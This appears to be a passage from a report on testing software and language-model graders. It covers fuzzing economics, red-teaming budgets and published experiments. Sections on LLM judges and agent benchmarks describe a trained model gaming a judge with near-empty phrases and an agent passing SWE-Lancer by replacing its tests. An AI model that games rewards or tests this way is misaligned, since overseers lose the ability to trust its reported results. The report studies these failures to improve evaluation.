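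If all *k* groups are the same size and random testing has found *j* of them, the next random test lands in a new group with probability 1 − *j*/*k*, so finding a new group takes 1/(1 − *j*/*k*) random tests on average. If a systematic test takes *c* times as long as a random one, the tester should switch once this average exceeds *c*, which happens when *j* is greater than *k*(1 − 1/*c*). The tester should therefore switch after finding half the groups if a systematic test takes twice as long, or 90% of them if it takes ten times as long.

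Real groups differ in size and nobody knows how many there are. The tester can instead record when each discovery occurred, fit an exponential curve to those times and predict when the next will come. The hybrid in the simulations used a cruder rule, which with *c* set to 5 meant switching after 25 units of time without a discovery. It still did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both.

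The hybrid relies on the systematic method using information about which groups the random tests have already covered. If the two stages share no information, 6,000 mechanical runs and a dozen red-team sessions will together find the same failures in either order. Running the patterns first helps if the red-teamer receives the failures they found and doesn't spend time rediscovering them. It also helps if the testers use the rate of new discoveries to decide when to stop.

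Testers of ordinary software can estimate the stopping point before they start. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats whether a test reaches each statement or branch of the code as a yes-or-no variable. It then applies a result from machine-learning theory about how many examples a learner needs to infer a rule over such variables. This gives a number of random tests, called the saturation point, beyond which more tests will, with a chosen probability, add almost no coverage. The paper checks this bound on thousands of Java programs. The method needs useful code coverage, which a language model does not provide, so the school in the grader example would have to count new kinds of failure instead.

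### The chance of a hit

Suppose each run of the patterns has probability *p* of exposing a particular failure. A run misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula also works for a system that fails only some of the time. If 1 in 100 generated answers can trigger the failure and the grader then fails half the time, *p* is 0.005.

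The school's 6,000 runs include only 500 of each pattern, so the chance of catching a failure depends heavily on whether all the patterns can trigger it or only one:

| Chance of triggering the failure in one run | At least one hit in 500 runs | At least one hit in 6,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 45% |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | 6% |

The last column applies only if every pattern triggers the failure at the stated rate. If just one pattern can trigger it, the other 5,500 runs are irrelevant and the middle column applies.

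The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists apply this "rule of three" to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

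For 6,000 clean runs the limit is 0.05%, and for the 500 runs of a single pattern it is 0.6%. If the school wants 95% confidence that all 12 limits hold at once, each limit needs a higher confidence level, which raises the limit per pattern to about 1.1%.

Even a low upper limit on the failure rate can allow many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. At a rate of 0.05%, a grader that marks 100,000 answers would make 50 such errors. But this estimate assumes that real answers resemble the test inputs. Students rarely copy out the question or contradict themselves with five sentences of filler in between, and they make mistakes that no pattern imitates.

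The limit also applies only to the kind of variation that the runs sampled. The pattern that submits correct answers has only 40 possible inputs, so 500 clean runs are very good evidence about those 40 questions. For a 41st question, the school has only 40 independent examples, so the limit is about 3/40, or 7.5%, and even that assumes the 40 are a random sample of the questions the school will use.

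A report of zero failures should therefore include the number of runs, how the tester chose the inputs and what counted as a failure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers count in different ways. In one Gemini report, for instance, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, with the number of attempts depending on the challenge's difficulty.

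Clean results are much more informative about common failures than rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a system that fails 0.1% of the time with one that fails half as often. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is 77% as likely from the worse system as from the better one, so it barely distinguishes them. With 6,000 prompts the figure drops to 5%, which is strong evidence for the better system. If both failure rates were 100 times lower, 6,000 clean prompts would provide almost no evidence either way.

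### What six dollars buys

Suppose a mechanical run costs $0.001 and an episode (one session in which a model red-teamer probes the grader) costs $0.50. Both prices include the grader's replies. Six dollars then buys 6,000 mechanical runs or 12 episodes, so *c* is 500.

At that ratio, Böhme and Paul's bound favours blind testing for any degree of confidence up to about 99.93%. But that is a result about covering most inputs, and the school may care more about one particular failure. If each episode has a 10% chance of finding it, 12 episodes find it with probability 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. For 6,000 mechanical runs to do equally well, *p* must satisfy

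1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.9¹²

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 4,700. The patterns are the better buy for any failure that they trigger more often than that, and the red-teamer is the better buy for anything rarer.

The break-even point does not depend on the budget, because doubling the budget doubles both exponents. In general, the break-even *p* is about −ln(1 − *r*)/*c*, where *r* is the chance that one episode finds the failure. If a better red-teamer finds the failure in half its episodes, the break-even point rises to about 0.0014, or 1 in 720.

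These figures are again based on the assumption that all 12 patterns are equally likely to trigger the failure. If only one pattern can trigger it, that pattern gets 500 runs for its share of the six dollars and needs to trigger the failure about once in 400 runs to match the episodes.

If no pattern can produce the failure, *p* is zero, and the chance of finding it, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is zero for every *n*. For example, the contradiction pattern could not have generated the earlier answer that begins "It is false that" with any seed, so spending more on fuzzing would not help. A red-teamer with a 10% chance of finding the failure per episode would probably find it within seven episodes.

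Kaur makes a related point about failed attacks as evidence. If an attack procedure succeeds 90% of the time against an unacceptably risky system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, one failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. At the assumed prices, those prompts would cost $4.40 and the attempt $0.50. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% for illustration, and a procedure that succeeded equally often against both systems would provide no evidence.

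The budget also leaves out the time to write the patterns. If a teacher or programmer spends three hours on them at an assumed $50 an hour, the $150 would have paid for 300 episodes. For a single test of a single grader, it may be cheaper to skip the patterns. They pay off when the school reuses them, since over 25 versions of the grader the set-up costs $6 per version, as much as the runs. A language model could also draft the patterns for much less, though someone would have to check the expectations.

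### Why each new discovery costs more

The break-even calculation applies to one failure at a time, but a real system has many, some much rarer than others. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, measured how quickly fuzzers find new failures when run for longer or on more machines.

The researchers used two coverage-guided fuzzers to test almost 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time. LibFuzzer ran for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing platform for open-source software, and on 25 benchmark programs that each contained a known vulnerability. AFL ran for days on six more programs, and for three months on one of them. The researchers removed the starting inputs that the OSS-Fuzz projects supplied, because many fuzzers stopped finding new behaviour almost immediately with those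 inputs.

The study simulated larger numbers of machines instead of running the fuzzers on thousands of them. To represent twice as many machines, it halved the time of every discovery. This assumes that the machines share their findings instantly and without overhead, so scaling up in practice would take more computing power.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries, so each additional vulnerability required multiplying the computing power. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained about 97% of the variation in vulnerabilities found on the 25 benchmark programs. Finding the same vulnerabilities sooner required much less additional computing power, since twice the machines took half the time. At that rate, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

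The hit formula explains both results. A failure with probability *p* per run has a 63% chance of turning up within 1/*p* runs. Suppose equal numbers of failures have rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the total runs is then expected to find roughly as many new failures as the previous doubling, but it takes twice as many additional runs. Böhme and Falk simulated failures with rates distributed this way and got curves much like the measured ones. The law does not hold if only one failure remains or if all the failures are equally rare.

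A few programs did not fit the pattern. For the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the XML library libxml2, coverage unexpectedly began to grow faster after a slow period, so the researchers extended those runs to three months and found two distinct phases of steady growth. A fuzzer that seems to have stopped making discoveries may not yet have reached the next part of the program.

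If the grader's failures follow the same law, the school can estimate when to stop. If each doubling of the runs reveals two new kinds of failure, going from 6,000 runs to 12,000 costs $6, or $3 per new failure. The next doubling costs $6 per new failure, and the one after that $12. The red-teamer costs $5 per new failure if each episode has a 10% chance of finding one. Under the switching rule, the school should therefore stop the patterns at about 14,400 runs, when the expected wait for the next new failure reaches 5,000 runs, or $5. The red-teamer's discoveries will also slow down, but the early ones should be cheaper than those the patterns would find by continuing.

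This favours a short mechanical stage over a long one. Böhme and Falk note that in software nobody has fuzzed before, most vulnerabilities turn up with relatively little computing power. However, their data come from ordinary programs, and the rates at which patterns trigger failures in a language model may be distributed differently.

### Expensive targets and falling prices

The six-dollar example depends on an episode costing 500 times as much as a mechanical run. That ratio is plausible when the system under test is an ordinary program or a small model that gives a short answer. It is much less plausible for a large model or an agent, because using a plain program to write the inputs saves only the attacker's share of the cost.

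Suppose each run of an agent costs $0.50, and a model red-teamer spends another $0.50 deciding what to try. A mechanical run then costs $0.50 and a one-run episode costs $1, so *c* is only 2. If an episode still has a 10% chance of finding a given failure, the patterns must trigger it in about 5% of runs to be worth using first. Few patterns will do that, except perhaps known-failure probes, so it makes sense to run those and leave out most of the random variations.

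Falling model prices reduce *c* too, at least when the target is an ordinary program whose running costs stay about the same. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of an episode fell at that rate while a mechanical run still cost $0.001, the advantage of blind testing would shrink quickly:

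| Assumed situation | Mechanical run | Episode | *c* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program, now | $0.001 | $0.50 | 500 | 0.02% |
| Ordinary program, one year later | $0.001 | $0.038 | 38 | 0.27% |
| Ordinary program, two years later | $0.001 | $0.003 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Expensive agent, now | $0.50 | $1.00 | 2 | 5.1% |

After two years, *c* would be below the 4.1 at which Böhme and Paul's model guarantees an advantage for random testing at 90% confidence.

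The decline may be slower than the table suggests. Roodman and Bye found that prices for a newly reached level of performance fall 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they describe benchmarks as an imperfect guide to market prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 24-fold and 3-fold a year for two mathematics benchmarks. Testers may also spend the savings on a stronger model. An episode then costs as much as before but finds more, which also raises the break-even point.

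When the target is also a language model, its price falls along with the attacker's. If both prices fall 13-fold, *c* doesn't change, and six dollars buys 13 times as much of either kind of testing.

Speed can matter as much as price, and the gap in speed is still wide. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares PDFuzzer, a fuzzer for PDF readers built with the help of a language model, with asking a model to write every test. PDFuzzer generated between 3 and 20 tests a second, while the models took more than 60 seconds per test, so *c* was at least 180 when measured in generation time. But the models cost only moderately more without PDFuzzer. For GPT-4o, the bill was $76 without it and $61 with it.

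*May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes another system, which puts a language model inside the testing loop for deep-learning software. Each round took about 24 seconds, but the whole evaluation cost about $41, or $0.39 per bug found. A tester with a deadline could therefore reasonably switch from blind tests to a language model at a different point than a tester with a fixed budget.

Fuzzing can also be the more expensive option. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) puts the cost of fuzzing one test target at $1.85 for 12 hours on three processors, but $61.58 for 24 hours on 50. Across 53 targets, the larger runs cost $3,264. Gondar, which combines the smaller fuzzing runs with language-model agents, cost less than the larger runs and found over three times as many vulnerabilities.

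## Experiments in which simple patterns broke language models and graders

Some inputs that break language models and graders are very simple, such as a single punctuation mark submitted as an answer. Someone looking for a clever attack may never think to try them, but a tester can list them in advance and check the results with a short program.

### Templates against commercial language services

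In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used CheckList, the template method mentioned earlier, to test sentiment-analysis services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These services label a text as positive, negative or neutral. One template was "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", and a program filled it with every combination of words from prepared lists. A language model suggested some of the words, but only while the researchers were preparing the tests.

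The services failed often, even on short sentences:

| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism is not negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Same, with the negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Changing a place name changes nothing | Cuba becomes Canada | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
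| Adding a random link or username changes nothing | A tweet with a meaningless link | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |

Ordinary benchmarks had not revealed such weaknesses. The research model BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark film reviews that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end. A model can probably label a film review correctly without understanding the negation, because the review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion that the template leaves out.

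Varying one parameter at a time also exposed a gender bias. Another template stated that one person was not a doctor and a second person was, then asked a reading-comprehension model who the doctor was. When the doctor was a woman and the other person a man, the model picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes swapped, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time. A tester who tried a single sentence by hand could easily have chosen the second version and missed the bias.

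The researchers published a selection of tests with high failure rates, so the table does not show how often a newly written template finds a fault. A session with the team behind Microsoft's service gives a better idea. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and had fixed many bugs customers reported. In about five hours, the team thought of about 30 tests and ran about 20. These revealed many bugs the team had not known about and planned to fix in the next version, but the paper does not give a count.

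Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 18 people to spend two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without help and, on average, each wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Another six received a list of language abilities to consider, such as negation and word order, and averaged 10.2 tests and 5.5 bugs. The remaining six had both the list and the template tools. Their tests contained 198 examples on average, compared with 5 for the group with only the list, but they found only slightly more bugs, 6.2 each.

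Most of the improvement therefore came from better ideas about what to test. Templates did help some people, since people without them sometimes tested the right ability with too few examples to expose the fault. But with six people per group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be due to chance.

### Near-empty answers that graders accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known failure of an automated grader, discovered by accident during a training run. One language model answered questions, and another, the judge, compared each answer with a reference answer. The first model earned a reward whenever the judge marked the two as matching. It eventually stopped answering the questions and wrote only short phrases that announce a solution without giving one. A single two-word phrase made up 94% of its replies, and the judge accepted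 about 90% of the replies as correct.

The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty answers: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six words or phrases that introduce a solution. They used each one as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. The oracle was trivial because the correct verdict was always "no". These answers are essentially the empty-answer pattern from the school's grader test.

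| Judge | Average rate of wrong acceptance | Highest rate for one answer on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The failures varied between benchmarks. As the judge, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as a correct answer on 57.7% of the questions in a benchmark of school competition mathematics, but on almost none in a benchmark of mixed subjects. A tester who tried the blank space only on the mixed questions would have concluded that the judge was safe. A program can easily try every answer on every benchmark.

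Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. Qwen2.5 72B's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

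Some obvious fixes made graders easier to fool. When the researchers had a smaller Qwen model reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, its error rate on the arithmetic questions rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Training worked much better. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. It then accepted the near-empty answers only 0.1% of the time on average, and it agreed with human graders about as well as the best of the other judges. Most of the improvement came from the graded answers, since training on them alone cut the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the opening sentences mainly helped with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

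A judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score on these tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, mentions a verifier that accepted 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A pattern set for graders therefore also needs correct answers.

### Newer judges and the effect on training

Some judges released in 2026 still have the weakness. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried 14 kinds of worthless answer on 471 mathematics problems, or 6,594 submissions per judge. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone punctuation symbol on 84.7% of the problems, but accepted none of the other 13 kinds on more than 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no kind on more than 1.5%. A tester who left out that symbol would have seen little difference between the two models.

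A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to this weakness. One judge trained for grading was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for its base model. Yet it accepted the lone symbol on 63% of problems, while the base model accepted it on 13%. The type of judge may matter more. *Checking the Checkers* reports that simple patterns fool judges that write out their verdicts in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges trained as classifiers resist them well. The classifier that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems.

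Lyu and colleagues also investigated which loopholes a model in training would exploit. Each training step used 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

256 × (share of answers that use the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

They call this number the pattern's exposure. It was tiny at first because only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted every match would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 answers per step. In their main experiments, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

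The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model to produce the patterns more often. When they then trained it on hard problems, it learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs. The first pattern it adopted was always the one with the highest exposure, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs. The model adopted none of the patterns when trained on easy problems, where honest answers also earn plenty of rewards.

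The school can rank its grader's failures in the same way. If the grader accepts 10% of blank answers and one student in 50 submits a blank, it gives 20 wrong marks per 10,000 answers. A strange symbol that the grader accepts 85% of the time causes fewer than one wrong mark per 10,000 answers if only one student in 10,000 types it. This ranking holds only while students behave the same way, and those who discover that the symbol works will use it more. The model in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run found its phrases without any such fine-tuning.

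### Constant replies and agents that do nothing

The same idea can test a whole benchmark. A null model gives the same reply to every question, so it should score close to zero. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested null models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with a reference model's. Fixed replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the comparisons.

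The researchers then wrote a reply by hand to exploit how this particular judge processed its prompt. The reply's win rate was 76.8% after the benchmark's correction for length, and an automatic search guided by the judge's responses raised this to 86.5%. The best real model with a verified score had 57.5%. Anyone can now rerun that reply as a known-failure probe, but a set of simple patterns written beforehand would not have contained it. Finding the weakness took a person's insight, and tests with simple patterns had suggested that the judge was sound.

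In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. τ-bench tests how agents handle customer requests such as changes to airline bookings. In 38% of the airline tasks the request is impossible, for example because the ticket is non-refundable, and the agent is supposed to refuse. For these tasks the benchmark checked only that the booking data had not changed, so an empty reply passed. Printing the entire database would pass another 2%, because some tasks only required the reply to contain a certain piece of text.

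These agents cost almost nothing to run, and each undeserved pass points to a task whose oracle is too weak. However, an agent that does nothing would miss some flaws. For example, Zhu and colleagues also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without solving any tasks, by replacing the benchmark's tests.

KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, used a fuzzer that was too narrow. The benchmark compared each program's output with the correct output on random arrays of numbers. The fuzzer varied the numbers but not the arrays' shape or memory layout, so programs that worked for only one shape passed, however many random numbers it tried. This overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

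Even the choice of input numbers can make a test useless. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the tests use only negative inputs, a program that always returns zero passes all of them.

They assessed ten agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. They also used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

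### Searching a whole vocabulary

A tester can try every token a language model uses, because the tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically with between 32,000 and 262,000 entries. Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username common enough in the first collection to get its own token may hardly appear in the training text, so the model learns almost nothing about it. When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may be unable to repeat it or may produce nonsense.

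The most famous of these "glitch tokens", " SolidGoldMagikarp", inspired the title of Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Their search first ranks tokens by numbers inside the model that indicate how much training each token received, then tests the most suspicious 2% by prompting the model to repeat them. A token fails the test if the model gives it less than a 1% chance of coming next when it should be almost certain.

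For one open model, OLMo, they also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in the vocabulary and found 191 failures. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens revealed 175, so the ranking made it possible to find 92% of the failures with 2% of the tests. However, the ranking requires access to the model's internal numbers, and a tester without that access has to try every token or start from known failures.

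Known failures carried over well between models with the same vocabulary. Several open models reuse the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Land and Bartolo tried tokens that had failed in those open models on OpenAI's closed models. Those older than GPT-4o all mishandled many of the tokens. But candidate tokens from Claude 2's vocabulary had no apparent effect on the Claude 3 models, probably because Anthropic had changed the vocabulary.

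In the models studied, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. A single file demonstrating very long Java variable names gave the programming model StarCoder2 several useless tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that variable names and their parts account for 44% of that model's under-trained tokens, and argues that developers could prevent many of them by giving large code repositories less influence over the vocabulary.

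Current models still mishandle many tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models, including several from 2026, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. For Qwen3.8-27B this meant about 745,000 prompts. Each model failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its vocabulary.

These rates do not mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because the test is much broader. It includes counting letters, which a model can get wrong even for a word it knows well. Leaving out the tokens that failed only the counting task would remove 15% to 29% of the failures, but at least 8% of every vocabulary would still fail. Some of those remaining failures may reflect the difficulty of spelling for models that read whole tokens. The evidence is thinner for the largest closed models. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of similar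 trouble with GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

The failures affect ordinary use. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome", a single glitch token, as a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues used 2,000 failing tokens per model in realistic tasks, such as answering questions about a name or copying it exactly. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

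The full list of failures also made a repair possible. For each bad token, a program searched for ordinary tokens that spell the same text and kept the combination that the model handled best. These replacements fixed 85.1% of the bad tokens on average and left all other tokens unchanged. Developers have to repeat the search, which takes up to about two hours on eight graphics chips, whenever they change the model.

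### Where the patterns came from

In many of these experiments, somebody knew about the weakness before anyone wrote the pattern. Zhao and colleagues got the idea for their phrases from the collapsed training run. Lyu and colleagues took their 14 patterns from two earlier papers, and other researchers had published odd tokens before Land and Bartolo automated the search for them. The high failure rates are therefore good evidence that a simple program can measure a known kind of weakness with few resources, but weaker evidence that it will discover a new kind. The Microsoft session is more informative about discovery because the team did not know which of its tests would fail.

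A program can at least extend a known weakness to new inputs. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million words and short sentences for those closest in meaning to three of their phrases. They tried six of the results on GPT-4o, which accepted them on average 5.4% to 26.3% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Qwen3.8-27B's good result does not prove that it is a better judge, because developers can train against published patterns. New strings of the same kind would be a fairer test.

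Blocking individual strings does little to prevent exploits. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of their training runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the model had exploited first. In both runs the model switched to a different pattern, and its first exploit came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

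## Benchmarks of known software bugs

Researchers can count the bugs a fuzzer misses by running it on software with known bugs. In two comparisons published in 2026, researchers did this and had language models look for the same bugs. One comparison used security holes in Java programs, where the fuzzer had an oracle that could detect a success. The other used logic bugs, which have no ready-made oracle.

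### Reaching a bug and triggering it

*More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, by Team Atlanta, the winners of a US government contest for automated bug-finding systems, tests the assumption that a fuzzer with more computing power finds more bugs. The full study, *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, uses 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source projects. Each vulnerability lets an attacker's input misdirect a sensitive operation, such as writing a file or running a system command. The fuzzer is Jazzer, a coverage-guided tool for Java with built-in oracles that report misuse of these operations.

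An input reaches a vulnerability if it makes the program carry out the sensitive operation, and triggers it only if the operation then does something it shouldn't. For example, a program might unpack ZIP archives without checking the file names inside them. Random bytes don't reach the vulnerability, because they aren't a valid archive and the program rejects them before writing anything. A valid archive with ordinary file names reaches the vulnerability but doesn't trigger it, because the program writes every file to the right folder. An archive triggers the vulnerability only if a file name in it leads outside that folder.

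Mutation is bad at lengthening a file name inside a ZIP archive, because the archive stores each name twice, along with its length and the position of the file. If a fuzzer inserts a few characters into one copy of the name, the other stored values no longer match, and the program may reject an archive that it accepted before.

Team Atlanta ran Jazzer on 50 processor cores for 24 hours on each of 53 test targets. Jazzer exploited 8 of the 54 vulnerabilities (15%), meaning that an input set off one of its oracles. It reached another 21 (39%) without exploiting them and never reached the remaining 25 (46%). Exploiting 18 of those 21 required an input that met intricate conditions, such as a strict file format or a particular series of calls. For the other three, Jazzer's feedback was missing or too shallow to guide it.

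The divide-by-zero fault described earlier is a small example of the same gap. *SeedSmith* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fuzzers that steer towards chosen functions also frequently fail to trigger a crash, even after long runs.

### More cores, no more bugs

Team Atlanta also ran a smaller version of the test, with three cores for 12 hours per target. Jazzer reached 26 vulnerabilities and exploited 8, compared with 29 reached and 8 exploited in the large run. The large run used about 33 times as many core-hours, or roughly five doublings, but produced no additional exploits. Under Böhme and Falk's exponential law, each doubling should have added about the same number of discoveries.

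The hit formula can be used to estimate how hard the other 46 vulnerabilities are for Jazzer. If each had a 1% chance of being exploited in the small run, then 33 such runs would exploit it with probability 1 − 0.99³³, or 28%, and the large run should have exploited about 13 of them. It exploited none, so for most of them the chance in the small run was probably well below 1%. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes independent runs, while a guided fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries.

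Coverage also levelled off early. Half the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes, and 70% did so within six hours. These times are probably from the large run on 50 cores, because the study plots coverage over 24 hours and only that run lasted that long. Three cores would need a little over four hours to do what 50 cores do in 15 minutes. The other 30% of targets took more than six hours, so a single time limit would stop some runs too early and others too late.

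### What the agents added

Gondar runs Jazzer and language-model agents at the same time. It first lists every sensitive operation in the program and discards those that an attacker probably can't misuse. With GPT-5 as the model, this step cut 8,262 candidates to 383 and kept 52 of the 54 real vulnerabilities. An exploration agent then reads the code between the program's entry point and each remaining operation, and writes inputs meant to reach it. An exploitation agent takes inputs that already reach an operation and tries to modify them to trigger the vulnerability. Jazzer receives the agents' inputs, including the failed ones, and mutates them.

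With its best model, Gondar exploited 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities. Cheaper models found nearly as many at a fraction of the cost:

| Setup | Exploited | Total cost | Cost per exploited vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | $98 | $12 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | $148 | $5 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 |
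| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 | $66 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |

Each Gondar total includes $98 for the same small fuzzing run. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, therefore added 21 vulnerabilities for about $50 in model fees, while more than $3,100 of extra fuzzing added none. The most expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also poor value at the margin, exploiting six more vulnerabilities than GLM-5 for an extra $2,659, or about $443 each. These figures cover only cloud computing and model fees, not the work of writing Gondar's 14,000 lines of code.

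The researchers also gave Jazzer parts of this help separately. When they gave it the locations of the vulnerable operations, it exploited 12 vulnerabilities instead of 8. When they switched off only the exploitation agent, Jazzer still received the exploration agent's inputs, which were designed to reach those operations, and the system exploited 18. The full system with the same model exploited 37. Good starting inputs helped, but Jazzer often broke their structure when it mutated them. Without the exploitation agent, the system exploited only two of the vulnerabilities that involve misdirected file paths, while the full system exploited eight.

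Agents also benefited from the fuzzer. Seven of the 37 bugs could be exploited only by combining Jazzer with the agents' inputs. In one case, in the coordination software Apache ZooKeeper, the agent produced archives that were almost right, and Jazzer's mutations produced one that worked. After each exploitation attempt, Gondar briefly fuzzes around the agent's inputs. This succeeded in 17% to 43% of the cases where the agent had failed, depending on the model.

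A language-model agent with no fuzzer exploited 16 of the vulnerabilities using Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the researchers told it the location and type of each one. Gondar, which had to find the locations itself, exploited 41 with the same model.

Mutation, which takes little compute, was therefore useful both before the model's work, when the fuzzer supplied inputs that reached vulnerable code, and afterwards, when it corrected small errors in inputs that the model had nearly got right. If fuzzing stopped before the model started, those errors would not be corrected this way.

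### Logic bugs without an oracle

Jazzer could detect when it had produced a successful exploit. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns logic bugs, which ordinary tools rarely detect even when an input triggers them. For this reason, when Anthropic had earlier used Claude to search for vulnerabilities, it concentrated on memory corruption, which often causes a crash or sets off a checking tool.

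The benchmark contains 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. Nine are in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in compression programs (three in zstd and one in Brotli). Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched source code and three runs per bug, and it could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. After each run, a grader fed the inputs to the program with and without the official fix. The bug counted as found if any input made the two versions behave differently.

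The researchers compared four methods:

- **Code review:** the model reads the code, forms hypotheses about rules it may break and tests them.
- **Informal correctness proofs:** the model tries to argue that the code always obeys its rules, and a step it can't justify points to a possible bug.
- **Model-assisted fuzzing:** the model works with a fuzzer.
- **Symbolic execution:** an engine treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions for reaching some point in the code and solves them to get a concrete input. Here the model directs the engine.

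In the blind trials, the model had to work out the broken rule from the code, while in the informed trials the researchers told it the rule.

| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
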